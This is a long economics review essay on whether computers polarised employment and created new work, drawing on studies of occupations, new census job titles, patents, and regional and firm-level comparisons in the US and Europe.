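In *The Polarization Myth*, Oesch and Piccitto (2019) reject the idea that employment in Western Europe polarised. They argue that polarisation would be surprising, because for decades technology had raised demand for skilled workers, trade had moved unskilled factory work to poorer countries, and schools and universities had turned out more educated people. These trends should all move employment towards better jobs. Polarisation also requires routine jobs to be in the middle of the job ladder, and many are near the bottom. Cashiers, assemblers and file clerks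 do routine work that needs little training, while the non-routine work of childcare workers and nursing assistants requires more training.

They also object to dividing occupations into three groups, as Goos and colleagues did. The groups differ greatly in size, and the lowest includes service and sales workers, although the international classification of occupations puts them at the same skill level as craft workers and machine operators. The groups also omit farm jobs, which were low-paid and disappearing. Goos and colleagues left out farming, teaching and public administration because some of the data were unreliable, but they report essentially the same results with those jobs included, so the omission of farming cannot be the whole explanation.

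Oesch and Piccitto studied Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom from 1992 to 2015, and Sweden from 1997. In each country they ranked detailed occupations by pay, education, prestige and job satisfaction in turn, and divided each ranking into five groups that each held a fifth of all workers at the start. On every ranking the top group grew most, from 20 per cent of employment to about 30, and in most cases the three lowest groups each lost three to five percentage points.

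The United Kingdom was the exception. Its occupations polarised when ranked by pay but upgraded when ranked by education, prestige or satisfaction. Two occupations account for most of the difference between the pay and education results. Care workers, whose numbers grew fast, are among the lowest-paid workers but not the least educated. Transport and stock clerks, whose numbers fell, have little schooling but are not in the lowest-paid fifth.

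Their figures for broad types of job, as shares of total employment, show where the growth was:

| Type of job | Germany | Spain | Sweden | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and business professionals | 13 → 24% | 4 → 15% | 14 → 23% | 18 → 27% |
| Production workers | 32 → 21% | 31 → 20% | 20 → 15% | 21 → 12% |
| Office clerks | 14 → 13% | 12 → 9% | 11 → 7% | 16 → 10% |
| Personal service workers | 15 → 10% | 21 → 21% | 21 → 20% | 15 → 16% |

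Production and office jobs shrank in all four countries, as the routine-task account predicts. The account also predicts growth in low-paid service work, but this grew only in the United Kingdom, by one percentage point, and was flat or falling in the other three countries.

The study has its own weaknesses. It ranks occupations by their pay in 2002, or 2006 for Germany, rather than in 1992. A 2011 change in how occupations are classified may exaggerate the most recent shifts. Oesch and Piccitto also left out people who worked fewer than 20 hours a week, which could hide growth in low-paid part-time jobs, although lowering the limit to eight hours did not change the German result. In Germany the middle fifth shrank slightly more than the bottom fifth, so they accept that mild polarisation may have accompanied the upgrading there.

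Oesch and Piccitto's findings contradict the claim that the replacement jobs were largely low-paid, but not the claim that computers replaced routine workers. In a shorter account of the study, they suggest that polarisation in Britain and America may have had more to do with schooling, wage-setting and migration than with technology, since countries with similar technology had such different results.

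### Polarisation before office computers

The timing of polarisation also makes it harder to attribute to computers. *Job polarization, structural transformation and biased technological change* (Bárány and Siegel, 2018) uses American census data from 1950 onwards and dates the start of polarisation to the 1950s, when hardly any offices had computers. The figures for 1950–60 show no clear pattern, but from 1960 onwards hours and pay both grew faster in low-paid and high-paid occupations than in those in the middle.

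They connect this to the decline of manufacturing, where routine jobs were most common. Suppose 60 per cent of manufacturing jobs and 30 per cent of service jobs are routine. If manufacturing shrinks from 40 to 20 per cent of employment, the routine share of all jobs falls from 42 to 36 per cent, although no factory or office has changed how it works. To measure this effect, Bárány and Siegel split the change in each occupation's share of employment into two parts:

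Change in share = Σ (average share within industry × change in industry's size) + Σ (change in share within industry × average size of industry)

where size means an industry's share of all jobs and Σ means adding up over industries. Between 1960 and 2007 the first part, the movement of jobs between industries, accounted for about a third of the fall in routine work. It also accounted for about half of the rise in manual work and a quarter of the rise in professional and managerial work.

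Polarisation began without computers, so it can't prove that they changed employment. Some of the change that later studies attribute to computers may be the continuation of an older shift from factories to services. Bárány and Siegel still explain polarisation by technology, arguing that productivity grew at different rates in different industries, but that technology need not be information technology.

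However, the shift to services cannot explain the roughly two-thirds of the decline in routine work that happened within industries. Clerical work also followed a different course from factory work. American office and clerical jobs grew between 1940 and 1980, when new technology mostly helped clerks rather than replacing them (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025, *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*). Since 1990, secretarial, administrative, billing and similar jobs have fallen by more than half as a share of employment. An earlier decline in factory work does not explain this reversal, whose timing fits the spread of office computers.

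### Jobs that did not come back after recessions

Between 1982 and 2017, routine occupations fell from 56 to 40 per cent of American employment, according to Jaimovich and Siu. Managerial, professional and technical jobs rose from 29 to 40 per cent, and non-routine manual jobs, such as cleaning and care, from 15 to 19 per cent.

The routine jobs lost in recessions since the late 1980s have not come back, so the losses have added up, and would have done so even if employers had cut no routine jobs between recessions. Jaimovich and Siu argue that this pattern is behind America's "jobless recoveries", in which output starts growing again but employment does not. Gaggl and Kaufmann reached a similar conclusion after classifying occupations differently, by how their employment moves with the business cycle.

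The recession that began in late 2007 was an extreme case. Autor reports that between 2007 and 2009 employment fell by 8 per cent in sales, office and administrative jobs and by 16 per cent in production, craft, repair and machine-operating jobs. There was almost no net change in professional, managerial and technical jobs or in low-skilled services.

A slump in demand can explain why firms cut jobs, but not why the jobs didn't return after demand recovered. Something more lasting must have changed. Software is one possible cause, but imports are another, since a factory that closes in a recession may stay closed if its customers have switched to foreign suppliers.

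In Europe, by contrast, Goos and colleagues found that the gap between the middle and the two ends widened fairly steadily from year to year, with little sign of the business cycle. The comparison with Jaimovich and Siu is rough, because Goos and colleagues averaged over 16 countries whose recessions differed, while Jaimovich and Siu followed routine jobs per head in one country.

### High-paid growth after 2010

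In the United States, polarisation has since stopped. Deming and colleagues found that it was strong between 2000 and 2010 and much weaker from 2010 to 2016. Between 2016 and 2022, the shares of employment in low-paid and middle-paid occupations each fell by about two percentage points, while the share in high-paid occupations rose by slightly more than four. The 2022 figures may still reflect the pandemic, which hit restaurants and personal services hard, but a second survey that runs to 2024 gives similar results.

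Low-paid service jobs in cleaning, food service, security and personal care grew quickly in the 2000s but levelled off in the early 2010s, well before the pandemic. Their share of employment is now roughly what it was twenty years ago. Health support, which includes home care aides, is the only exception. Deming and colleagues think the main reason is that low-paid labour became scarcer and more expensive. If so, the earlier growth in these jobs depended on cheap labour as well as on the limits of computers.

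Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew from 6.5 per cent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 per cent in 2024, and computer occupations such as software development made up about 60 per cent of the increase. Losses spread to shops, with 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, although the economy had added more than 19 million jobs. Deming and colleagues consider online retail the likely cause, and note that it also created work for delivery drivers and warehouse staff. Office and administrative jobs declined by 22 per cent in the decade to 2022, compared with 12 per cent in the decade to 2012. Some of the matching growth in management may be only a change of title, as when a firm renames its supervisors managers.

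The mix of occupations changed less in the computer era than before it. Deming and colleagues measured this change, which they call churn, by adding up the rises and falls in the employment shares of 20 broad occupation groups over each decade. For example, the fall in sales jobs from 10.8 to 9.1 per cent of employment between 2012 and 2022 adds 1.7 percentage points. Churn was lower from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period since 1880, and highest from 1940 to 1970, when farm work was still disappearing. Because it uses only 20 groups, the measure misses changes within a group, such as an accounts office replacing bookkeeping clerks with data-entry staff.

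Europe seems to have moved in the same direction. *Job Polarisation has increased inequality across Western Europe* (2019), from the Brussels think tank FEPS, describes polarisation as strong in the late 1990s and 2000s and slower since. Eurofound's *Drivers of recent job polarisation and upgrading in Europe* (2014) reports that most net job losses in 2011–13 were in middle-paid and low-to-middle-paid work in construction and manufacturing, while high-paid jobs kept growing. In the United Kingdom, Oesch and Piccitto found polarisation by pay in the 1990s and early 2000s but strong upgrading from 2008 to 2015. *The Anatomy of Job Polarisation in the UK* (2015) instead finds polarisation in all three decades between 1979 and 2012, although top jobs always grew more than bottom ones.

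This shift makes the new jobs better paid on average. It may also make them harder for displaced workers to get, because most professional jobs require a degree and the services that once hired people without one have fewer openings.

### Middle- and low-income countries

There is less evidence from poorer countries. *De-routinization of Jobs and Polarization of Earnings* (Longmuir, Schröder and Targa, 2020) compared surveys of workers aged 25 to 55 in 35 rich and developing countries, with data up to 2016. The share of workers in routine occupations fell in 30 of them, all but Brazil, Egypt, India, Peru and Slovakia. Longmuir and colleagues describe this as job polarisation, but their test measures only whether employment moved from routine to non-routine work, which could happen through growth in professional jobs alone.

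In a study of 38 countries that Longmuir and colleagues cite, Mahutga and co-authors concluded instead that the move away from routine work was mainly a feature of rich countries. Four of the five exceptions to the pattern are developing economies, which gives that view some support. Where many people still work on farms, routine factory and office jobs may be better than the work they replace and may still be growing in number.

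Information technology also created some of those jobs. Cheap communications let companies in rich countries move call centres, data processing and software work abroad, and the resulting industries in India and the Philippines together employ several million people. In India these workers are a very small part of the labour force, so they cannot explain much of the national pattern, but they do affect the count of jobs lost and gained. When an American insurer moves its claims processing to Manila, the lost clerical jobs appear in American statistics, while the jobs that replace them appear only in Philippine statistics.

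## What new job titles reveal about new work and its pay

Counts of occupations miss new kinds of work that appear within an existing occupation. For example, someone who moves from maintaining payroll systems to building artificial intelligence may stay in the same census occupation, "computer scientists and systems analysts". Several economists have therefore used job titles, which are much more detailed, to find out what new work appeared and how well it pays.

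### How a job title counts as new

People who fill in the US census describe their job in their own words. Coders at the Census Bureau look up each answer in an index of about 35,000 titles to assign it to one of several hundred occupations. If the coders keep finding a title they can't place, their managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The Bureau added "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. Economists call a job "new work" if its title appears in the index for the first time.

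Titles can enter the Census Bureau's index long after the work begins. The Wright brothers gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910, but "airplane designer" did not enter the index until 1950. Many new titles also describe a narrower version of old work, such as "technician, fingernail", which was added in 2000 although people had long looked after fingernails.

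Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) identified new titles for *New Frontiers* by comparing each edition of the index with the one before, from 1930 to 2018. They used software to pick out candidates, then removed rewordings by hand, such as "software applications developer", because the index already contained "software developer". They also searched digitised books for the titles and found that a typical new title entered the index in roughly the decade when its use in print peaked, or the decade before.

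The Bureau does not systematically remove old titles, because someone might still use them, so the index can show which kinds of work appeared but not which disappeared.

### Estimating how many people do new work

Public census files give each worker's occupation but not their exact title. The usual way around this comes from Lin (2011), in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, and it uses the titles themselves as a guide:

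Employment in new work = (new titles ÷ all titles) × employment in the occupation

If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method counts 5 per cent of its workers as doing new work, or 20,000 people in an occupation of 400,000.

The method assumes that new titles immediately have as many workers as old ones. If the ten new titles had only 500 workers each, the correct figure would be 5,000, or just over 1 per cent. The method also gives an occupation the same share of new work everywhere, although new work is more common in cities. And it can't be used to compare the pay of people in new and old titles within an occupation, because it doesn't identify which workers hold new titles.

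Lin used an unusual 1971 survey that recorded workers' detailed titles to test the assumption that an occupation's share of new titles reflects its share of workers with new titles. In a working-paper version of the study, Lin (2009) reports that the first share accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in the second. But only 3,885 of the 12,695 titles appeared in the survey, and most new titles had almost no workers.

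By this method, 8.5 per cent of workers in 1980 did work that officials had not catalogued in 1965. The figure was 8.2 per cent in 1990, counting titles added since 1977, and 4.4 per cent in 2000, counting titles added since 1990. The sharp drop in 2000 may not reflect a real slowdown. Lin warns against comparing the figures over time, because the sources and methods changed. The 2000 figure also covers a shorter period.

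In their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues directly counted workers with new job titles. They used confidential answers from 2011 and 2014–23 to the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the Census Bureau. Software matched the job descriptions of about 18 million workers to the closest title in their occupation. By this count, 18.3 per cent of workers had titles added since 1970, compared with 33 per cent by Lin's method.

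| Occupation group | New work by Lin's method | New work from workers' own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 45% | 7% |
| Transport | 25% | 7% |
| Professionals | 33% | 18% |
| Technicians | 39% | 39% |
| Health services | 43% | 54% |
| All workers | 33% | 18% |

Sales has many new job titles that few people use. The direct count of new work may be a little low because Autor and colleagues treated doubtful matches as old work, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap in sales.

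### Why "most jobs are new" does not mean that new jobs replaced old ones

Using Lin's method, Autor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production jobs. It is tempting to conclude that new jobs have made up for the old ones that machines took over, but a share of new jobs cannot show this. Take three invented economies that each start with 1,000 jobs paying $50,000:

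| | Old jobs left | New jobs | Pay in new jobs | Total jobs | Share of jobs that are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No old jobs lost | 1,000 | 1,500 | $60,000 | 2,500 | 60% |
| Lost jobs replaced at lower pay | 400 | 600 | $35,000 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Most lost jobs not replaced | 200 | 300 | $60,000 | 500 | 60% |

Employment statistics rule out the last case for the United States, which has far more jobs now than in 1940. They don't show how the new jobs compare with the lost ones in pay or stability, or whether the people who lost jobs got the new ones. The 60 per cent figure also combines the postwar decades, when a lot of new work appeared in factories and offices, with the computer era, when much less did.

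The estimated share of current jobs that are new since 1940 is probably too high. If Lin's method overstates new work since 1940 by as much as it overstates new work since 1970, the true share would be about a third. The error may be smaller for older titles, which have had longer to gain workers, but it is still uncertain whether the true share exceeds half.

### From factories and offices to professions and care

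Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work. Typists, bookkeepers and machine operatives gained many new titles. Autor and colleagues found that after 1980 new work became much scarcer in construction, transport, production and clerical jobs. It grew mainly in high-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. In *Did the Computer Revolution Shift the Fortunes of U.S. Cities?*, Berger and Frey (2016) similarly found that technological change favoured routine skills in the 1970s, but that after 1980 new titles appeared mainly in work that required abstract skills.

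Among graduates, new professional work made up for the whole decline in new middle-paid work. Among people who had not gone beyond high school, most of the replacement was in low-paid personal and health services, and new professional work increased only modestly. Job polarisation therefore came from the kinds of new jobs that appeared as well as from the loss of old ones.

The direct counts in the 2026 paper allow a comparison between each group's share of new work and its share of all employment. For 1950, new work means titles added since 1930, and for 2011–23 it means titles added since 1970.

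| Occupation group | Share of all jobs, 1950 | Share of new work, 1950 | Share of all jobs, 2011–23 | Share of new work, 2011–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 28% | 26% | 8% | 6% |
| Clerical and administrative | 15% | 16% | 14% | 12% |
| Managers and professionals | 14% | 15% | 38% | 41% |
| Technicians | 2% | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| Health services | 0.4% | 2% | 3% | 10% |

Managers and professionals now do about two-fifths of all new work, but they also hold almost two-fifths of all jobs. New work is much more concentrated among technicians, who are well paid, and in health services, which rank second from the bottom in pay. These figures can't show whether new work made an occupation grow or whether growing occupations attracted new titles.

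### Patents that help workers and patents that replace them

To find out what part technology played, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of each occupation. They wanted to separate two kinds of invention:

- **Automation** patents resemble the tasks that workers do, as described in the US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. A 1976 patent for an "automatic mail processing apparatus" matched the work of mail handlers.
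- **Augmentation** patents resemble what an occupation produces, which the economists inferred from its titles in the census index. A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails matched the occupation that includes nail technicians.

Their software turned each text into numbers representing the meanings of its words, so that it could detect related ideas in different wording. It then scored how similar each patent was to each occupation. The economists kept the closest 15 per cent of matches in each decade and gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

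The same invention can help some workers and replace others. For example, a patent for storing confidential information counts as augmentation for computer scientists and as automation for billing clerks.

The method measures similar wording, not what happened when a firm used the invention, so a patent for a wash-and-wear coat counts as automation of laundry work. It also misses inventions that firms keep secret. Occupations with many automation patents tend to have many augmentation patents (the correlation was 0.74 after 1980), which makes the two effects hard to separate. The comparison therefore depends on occupations where one kind was relatively more common, such as automation for machinists and augmentation for industrial engineers after 1980.

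An occupation with 10 per cent more augmentation patents gained about 2 per cent more new titles over a decade. Automation patents made little difference once the analysis accounted for augmentation. This fits the idea that new tasks come from inventions that extend what people can produce, rather than from machines that replace people.

New work also depended on demand, not only on technology. When Chinese imports reduced demand for American products, the affected occupations gained fewer new titles, a slowdown they had not shown before 1990. Occupations gained more new titles where changes in the population's age structure raised demand. These changes help to explain the new titles among housekeepers, waiters and practical nurses, whereas augmentation patents mostly explain those among electrical engineers and systems analysts. Much of the new low-paid work may therefore have had little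 to do with computers.

### The test with breakthrough patents

A link between patents and employment doesn't prove that the patents changed employment. If people want more medical scans, for example, hospitals hire more staff and inventors develop better scanners. Autor and colleagues therefore looked for changes in patenting that began long before the changes in employment.

The study used "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that the invention was original and that others built on it. A field with 10 per cent more breakthroughs had about 4 per cent more patents two decades later. Fields that were already busy were no more likely to have breakthroughs in the following decade, so the breakthroughs do not seem to be a by-product of existing activity.

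The economists then identified occupations with high exposure to breakthroughs from 20 years earlier and used only the later patents that those breakthroughs predicted. The idea is that an inventor's breakthrough in 1970 is unlikely to be a response to demand for a particular occupation in 1990. They estimated

100 × Δln(E) = β₁ × Aug + β₂ × Aut + controls

where E is employment in an occupation within an industry, Δln(E) is its proportional growth per decade, and Aug and Aut are the logarithms of its augmentation and automation patents. The controls remove differences in growth between industries and between broad groups of occupations.

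From 1940 to 2018, 10 per cent more augmentation raised employment by 0.36 per cent per decade, while 10 per cent more automation reduced it by 0.42 per cent. The next table splits this period in two. The "simple" rows use all patents, and the "breakthrough" rows use only the part of patenting predicted from earlier breakthroughs.

| Effect of 10% more patents on employment, per decade | 1940–80 | 1980–2018 |
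|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, simple | +0.21% | +0.08% |
| Augmentation, breakthrough | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automation, simple | −0.03% | −0.20% |
| Automation, breakthrough | −0.28% | −0.51% |

Automation became more harmful to employment after 1980, while the benefit from augmentation did not grow and may have shrunk. The evidence for this change is weaker than the evidence that automation and augmentation patents have opposite effects. The breakthrough estimates for 1940–80 are so imprecise that they are also consistent with no change between the periods, and Autor and colleagues consider their measures too new for a firm conclusion. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar weakening of the reinstatement effect in the national accounts, using very different data.

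The estimates compare occupations within the same industry, so they don't measure how many jobs technology created or destroyed overall. If hospitals employed 100 more technicians and 100 fewer clerks, technicians would appear to have gained from technology even though total employment was unchanged.

Augmentation also seems to have raised pay slightly. After adjusting for changes in who worked in each occupation, 10 per cent more augmentation increased the wage bill by 0.44 per cent, which is 0.08 percentage points more than it increased employment. Automation reduced the wage bill by no more than it reduced employment, so there was no sign of lower average pay for the jobs that remained. (Individual workers in those occupations could still have lost earnings.)

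### How much more new work pays

In 2011–23, workers with job titles added since 1970 earned 15.6 log points (about 17 per cent) more than other workers, mostly because these titles are more common in well-paid occupations. In their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues therefore compared people in the same occupation, industry and county who were alike in education, age, sex and race. Among them, the gap was 1.8 log points, or about $1,100 a year on a salary of $60,000.

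The difference between these two figures also helps explain why Lin found a premium of more than 30 log points in 1990 and 2000. He compared people across occupations. In one of the occupations with the most new work, network systems and data communication analysts, 29 of the 30 titles were new in 2000. His estimate therefore partly reflects the high pay of computing and similar occupations, whether or not a particular worker's title was new.

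New work linked to technology pays 3.8 log points more than comparable older work, while other new work pays only 1.0 log point more. Technology-linked work makes up about a third of new work. Autor and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to separate new titles that came from new technology, such as "database administrator", from those that came from changes in tastes or incomes, such as "conference planner". When they checked 100 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 95.

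The premium is also largest for the newest titles:

| When the title entered the index | All new work | Technology-linked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–80 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| 2000–2018 | +4.7 | +9.1 | +3.0 |

*Pay in 2011–23 compared with similar workers in titles that existed by 1970, in log points.*

Autor and colleagues attribute the pay premium for new work to scarce skills. Few people can do a new kind of work at first, so employers pay more for it. The premium fades as more people learn the skills.

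But all these wages come from the same few years, so nobody tracked whether a title's pay premium shrank after its introduction. The newest titles may be better paid than the older ones ever were. Autor and colleagues reply that the pattern appears in both technology-linked and other work, and there is no obvious reason why the newest titles of both kinds should be inherently better paid. This makes a fading premium the more likely explanation, though it doesn't prove it.

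Another possibility is that more capable people choose new work and would have earned more anyway. To examine this, Autor and colleagues linked the records of 1.8 million workers in the 1940 and 1950 censuses. People who had done new work in 1940 earned 1.0 log point more in 1950 than similar workers, whether or not they were still doing new work. When the comparison also accounts for 1940 earnings, the advantage falls to 0.7 log points and the margin of error just includes zero. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) describes the 1.0-point advantage as evidence that workers gained lasting skills, which seems too strong given the second estimate.

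### A premium in a low-paid occupation

The premium compares new work with older work in the same occupation, so even a genuine premium doesn't mean that new jobs pay as well as lost ones. For example, job titles added since 2000 that are not linked to technology pay 3.0 log points more than comparable work, but their unadjusted pay is about 10 per cent lower than that of work that existed by 1970. Many of these jobs are in low-paid occupations.

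A new kind of job can pay more than is usual in its occupation and still pay less than a job that has disappeared. Suppose a clerk's job paying $40,000 disappears and a new kind of care job appears in an occupation that usually pays $25,000. With a premium of 3 per cent, the new job pays $25,750. A study of new titles would correctly record the premium, even though the new job pays $14,250 less than the lost one.

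Autor and colleagues note in a 2026 summary of their research that new work for people without a college degree is now more often in health and personal services, and that these jobs tend to be lower-paid and less specialised than the earlier factory and office work. In 1940–50, production and clerical jobs made up more than 40 per cent of the new work done by people with less than four years of college, but by 2011–23 they made up less than a quarter.

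### Who gets new work

Younger and more educated workers are more likely to do new work, even within the same occupation, industry and county. In 2011–23, an average of 18.3 per cent of all workers did new work. People with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do it than people who had only finished high school. The age differences were smaller, with workers aged 55 to 64 being 0.8 points less likely to do new work than those under 30. Autor and colleagues suggest that young people and graduates may find it easier to learn the skills.

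Self-employed people were about three percentage points less likely than employees to do new work, so new work isn't mainly freelancing. However, the title records don't include how long the jobs last, so they provide little evidence about stability.

New job titles also can't show whether people who lost routine jobs moved into new ones. The nearest evidence comes from linked census records for 1940 and 1950. Of the people who did new work in 1940, 19 per cent were doing new work ten years later, compared with 7 per cent of those who had been in older kinds of work. People with experience of new work were also more likely to move into the titles that appeared during the 1940s. If that is still true, workers in recently created jobs are better placed to get the next new ones than workers in declining occupations.

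Local demand can increase new work to some extent. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in certain counties. By 1950, people who had lived and worked in those counties before the war were 0.4 percentage points more likely to be doing new work than similar people elsewhere, compared with an average of 5.7 per cent doing such work. Technology-linked titles, the better-paid kind, made up 85 to 90 per cent of the extra new work that the factories brought.

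### Less need for graduates as a technology ages

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, found that the jobs a technology creates become less likely to require a degree as the technology matures. They identified 6,259 technologies from patents and Wikipedia and searched for them in 300 million job advertisements. According to NBER, 57 per cent of the jobs associated with a new technology require a degree, compared with 34 per cent for technologies that are 80 years old.

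They attribute this to graduates being better at learning unfamiliar methods, an advantage that shrinks as the methods become standard. This pattern resembles the fading pay premium for new titles, and the evidence has a similar weakness. The advertisements are from 2011–23, so the comparison is mostly between old technologies and new ones. Technologies from the 1940s may have needed fewer graduates from the start, when far fewer people had degrees.

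The amount of work for graduates also depends on how quickly new technologies appear. Hassan and colleagues estimate that about 25 to 30 appeared each year before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. A surge like this leaves the economy with many young technologies at once, which creates a lot of work for graduates. As the technologies age, more of the work should open up to people without degrees.

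New jobs may come too late to help the workers whom a technology displaces. The number of jobs associated with a technology peaks about 35 years after its introduction, by which time a clerk who was 45 when new software replaced her would be 80.

### Few jobs in new industries

New technology can also create entire industries, but these have employed very few people. In *Industrial Renewal in the 21st Century*, Berger and Frey (2015) compared the Census Bureau's industry indexes for 2000 and 2010. Of the 283 titles that appeared only in the 2010 index, they judged that 71 came from new technology, including video streaming, social networking and wind farms. They excluded the rest, which included reclassifications, public agencies, individual companies such as eBay and industries that grew because tastes changed.

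About 0.5 per cent of American workers were in these new industries in 2010. The share was 1.8 per cent in the San Jose area, which includes Silicon Valley, and 0.2 per cent in Grand Rapids, Michigan. These workers were well educated and earned more than twice the US median wage. Berger and Frey estimated these numbers with Lin's method, so they are approximate.

*Wealth creation, not job creation is impact of tech industries*, the Oxford Martin School's summary of the research, presents the 0.5 per cent as the share of US jobs that the technology industry is responsible for. This is misleading because the figure leaves out older technology industries and new occupations in other industries. For example, it omits cybersecurity analysts at banks, whose work is new, because banking is not a new industry.

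## Comparing places, industries and firms that adopted computers

Occupation counts and job titles show how work changed as computers spread, but not how it would have changed without them. To estimate the difference, economists compare places, industries or firms that adopted many computers with others that adopted few. These comparisons give good evidence that computers reduced demand for routine work, but less direct evidence on whether the economy as a whole gained or lost jobs.

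### Separating the effect of computers from local booms

A booming city buys more computers and also hires more people, so a simple comparison would credit computers with jobs that the boom created. A struggling factory might install software to cut costs, and the same comparison would then blame the software for job losses that the factory's troubles caused. Researchers therefore look for something that changed how much technology a place or firm adopted but had no other connection with its hiring. They can use, for example, a network that reached some towns years before others, or a subsidy that only some firms received.

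The most common approach, which economists call a shift-share instrument, predicts a region's computer spending from the industries it already had. Suppose insurers across a country spend an extra $2,000 per worker on computers, while hotels spend an extra $500. In a region where 40 per cent of people work in insurance and the rest in hotels, computer spending should rise by $1,100 per worker. In a region with 10 per cent in insurance, it should rise by $650. Researchers then compare job growth in the two regions using only this predicted spending, which a local building boom can't affect.

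Prytkova, Petit and colleagues used this approach in *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies* to study 40 digital technologies in European regions, and found that together the technologies raised employment. The method assumes that without these technologies, employment would have grown at the same rate in regions with many insurers as in regions with many hotels. If insurance was growing quickly for some other reason, such as deregulation, the method would attribute the extra jobs to computers.

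### Routine work in American regions, rich-country industries and Norwegian firms

Autor and Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*, compared 722 American commuting zones between 1980 and 2005. A commuting zone is a group of counties in which most people both live and work. They measured each zone's routine share, meaning the share of its workers who were in the most routine third of occupations at the start. They also predicted this share from the industries each zone had in 1950, long before office computers, to avoid picking up temporary local conditions.

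Commuting zones that began with more routine jobs adopted computers faster, and more of their less educated workers moved into service jobs such as cleaning, food preparation and personal care. Nationally, these jobs rose from about 13 to 20 per cent of the hours worked by people without a college education. Autor and Dorn argue that software makes goods cheaper but can't do service work such as cleaning hotel rooms, so if people want more services as well as more goods, labour moves into services. The differences between zones are stronger evidence of a connection between computers and the growth of service jobs than national job counts are.

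*Has ICT Polarized Skill Demand?* (Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen, 2014) compared industries instead of places, using data for the United States, Japan and nine European countries from 1980 to 2004. It measured demand by each education group's share of the wage bill. Industries that invested faster in information and communication technology shifted wage spending from workers with a mid-level education to highly educated ones. The least educated were largely unaffected. Technology could account for up to a quarter of the growth in demand for highly educated workers.

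The spread of broadband in Norway provides a cleaner test, because a government programme extended coverage to different municipalities at different times. In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015) followed firms and workers from 2001 to 2007, the main years of the expansion. Broadband made skilled workers more productive and improved their pay and job prospects, while less skilled workers did worse. The economists concluded that broadband helped people with non-routine analytical work and replaced some routine work that others did.

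These three studies show which workers gained relative to others, but not whether the total number of jobs rose.

### Why a local difference is not a national total

*Racing With or Against the Machine?* (Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn, 2019) similarly compares 238 regions in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. It classes clerks and machine operators as routine workers. On average, they made up 22 per cent of a region's workers, ranging from 13 to 34 per cent.

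They also divided industries into two groups. Tradable industries, such as manufacturing, transport and finance, can sell their products to other regions. Local services, such as construction, shops, schools and hospitals, mostly serve people nearby. A third of jobs in tradable industries were routine, compared with 13 per cent in local services.

In regions whose routine share was one percentage point higher at the start, tradable employment grew 0.12 to 0.24 per cent a year more slowly, while employment in local services grew 0.18 to 0.27 per cent a year faster. Total employment grew at about the same rate whatever the routine share.

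It is tempting to conclude that computers had no effect on the number of jobs in Europe, but the comparison can't show this. Suppose one town adopts new software, another does not, and the first town's job growth is 100 jobs higher. Very different totals are possible:

| Case | Town with software | Town without | Difference | Total for both towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software creates jobs | +100 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
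| Jobs move between towns | +50 | −50 | 100 | 0 |
| Competition destroys jobs | 0 | −100 | 100 | −100 |

The comparison also leaves out any effect that is the same in both towns, such as lower prices in every shop. To estimate a national total, economists therefore have to model trade between places and how people spend their income.

### Three effects on jobs in Europe

Gregory and colleagues built such a model, and it is the most direct test of whether job creation kept pace in Europe. In the model, cheaper computers affect employment in three ways:

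- **Substitution.** Firms use computers in place of clerks and machine operators, and reorganise production to use more of the routine tasks that have become cheap.
- **Cheaper products.** Lower costs reduce prices, so firms sell more and need more workers.
- **Local spending.** The extra sales raise incomes in the region, and people spend part of the money on local services.

The change in labour demand, at unchanged wages, is

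ΔL = Σ A × (1 − σ − σ × N/T)

where Σ means adding up over regions and, for each region,

- T is the number of jobs in tradable industries and N is the number in local services;
- σ measures how much customers respond to prices, so that if σ is 1.5, a price cut of 1 per cent raises sales by about 1.5 per cent;
- A = (1 − κ) × ρ × s × T, in which κ is labour's share of the cost of a task, ρ is the change in the cost of computers for routine tasks relative to other tasks, and s is the routine share of tradable jobs.

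Computers became cheaper, so ρ and A are both negative. The 1 inside the brackets therefore represents jobs lost to substitution, and the two terms with σ represent jobs gained from cheaper products and local spending.

Gregory and colleagues estimated σ at 1.5, which means cheaper products created about one and a half times as many jobs in tradable industries as substitution removed. At unchanged wages, substitution would have reduced employers' demand for workers by 22 million, while cheaper products would have added 34 million and local spending would have added 50 million.

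Actual employment changes by less than this, because employers who want more workers have to pay more to attract them. The economists assumed, based on earlier research, that a 1 per cent rise in pay increases the supply of labour by 0.5 per cent. The table shows the resulting changes in employment over the whole period, which depend on where the owners of firms spend their profits.

| Effect on employment, 1999–2010 | Profits spent in the same region | Profits spent outside Europe |
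|---|---|---|
| Substitution | −6.03 million | −6.03 million |
| Cheaper products | +9.08 million | +9.08 million |
| Local spending | +16.59 million | +9.15 million |
| Net change | +19.64 million | +12.20 million |
| Plausible range for the net change | +4 to +102 million | −6 to +75 million |

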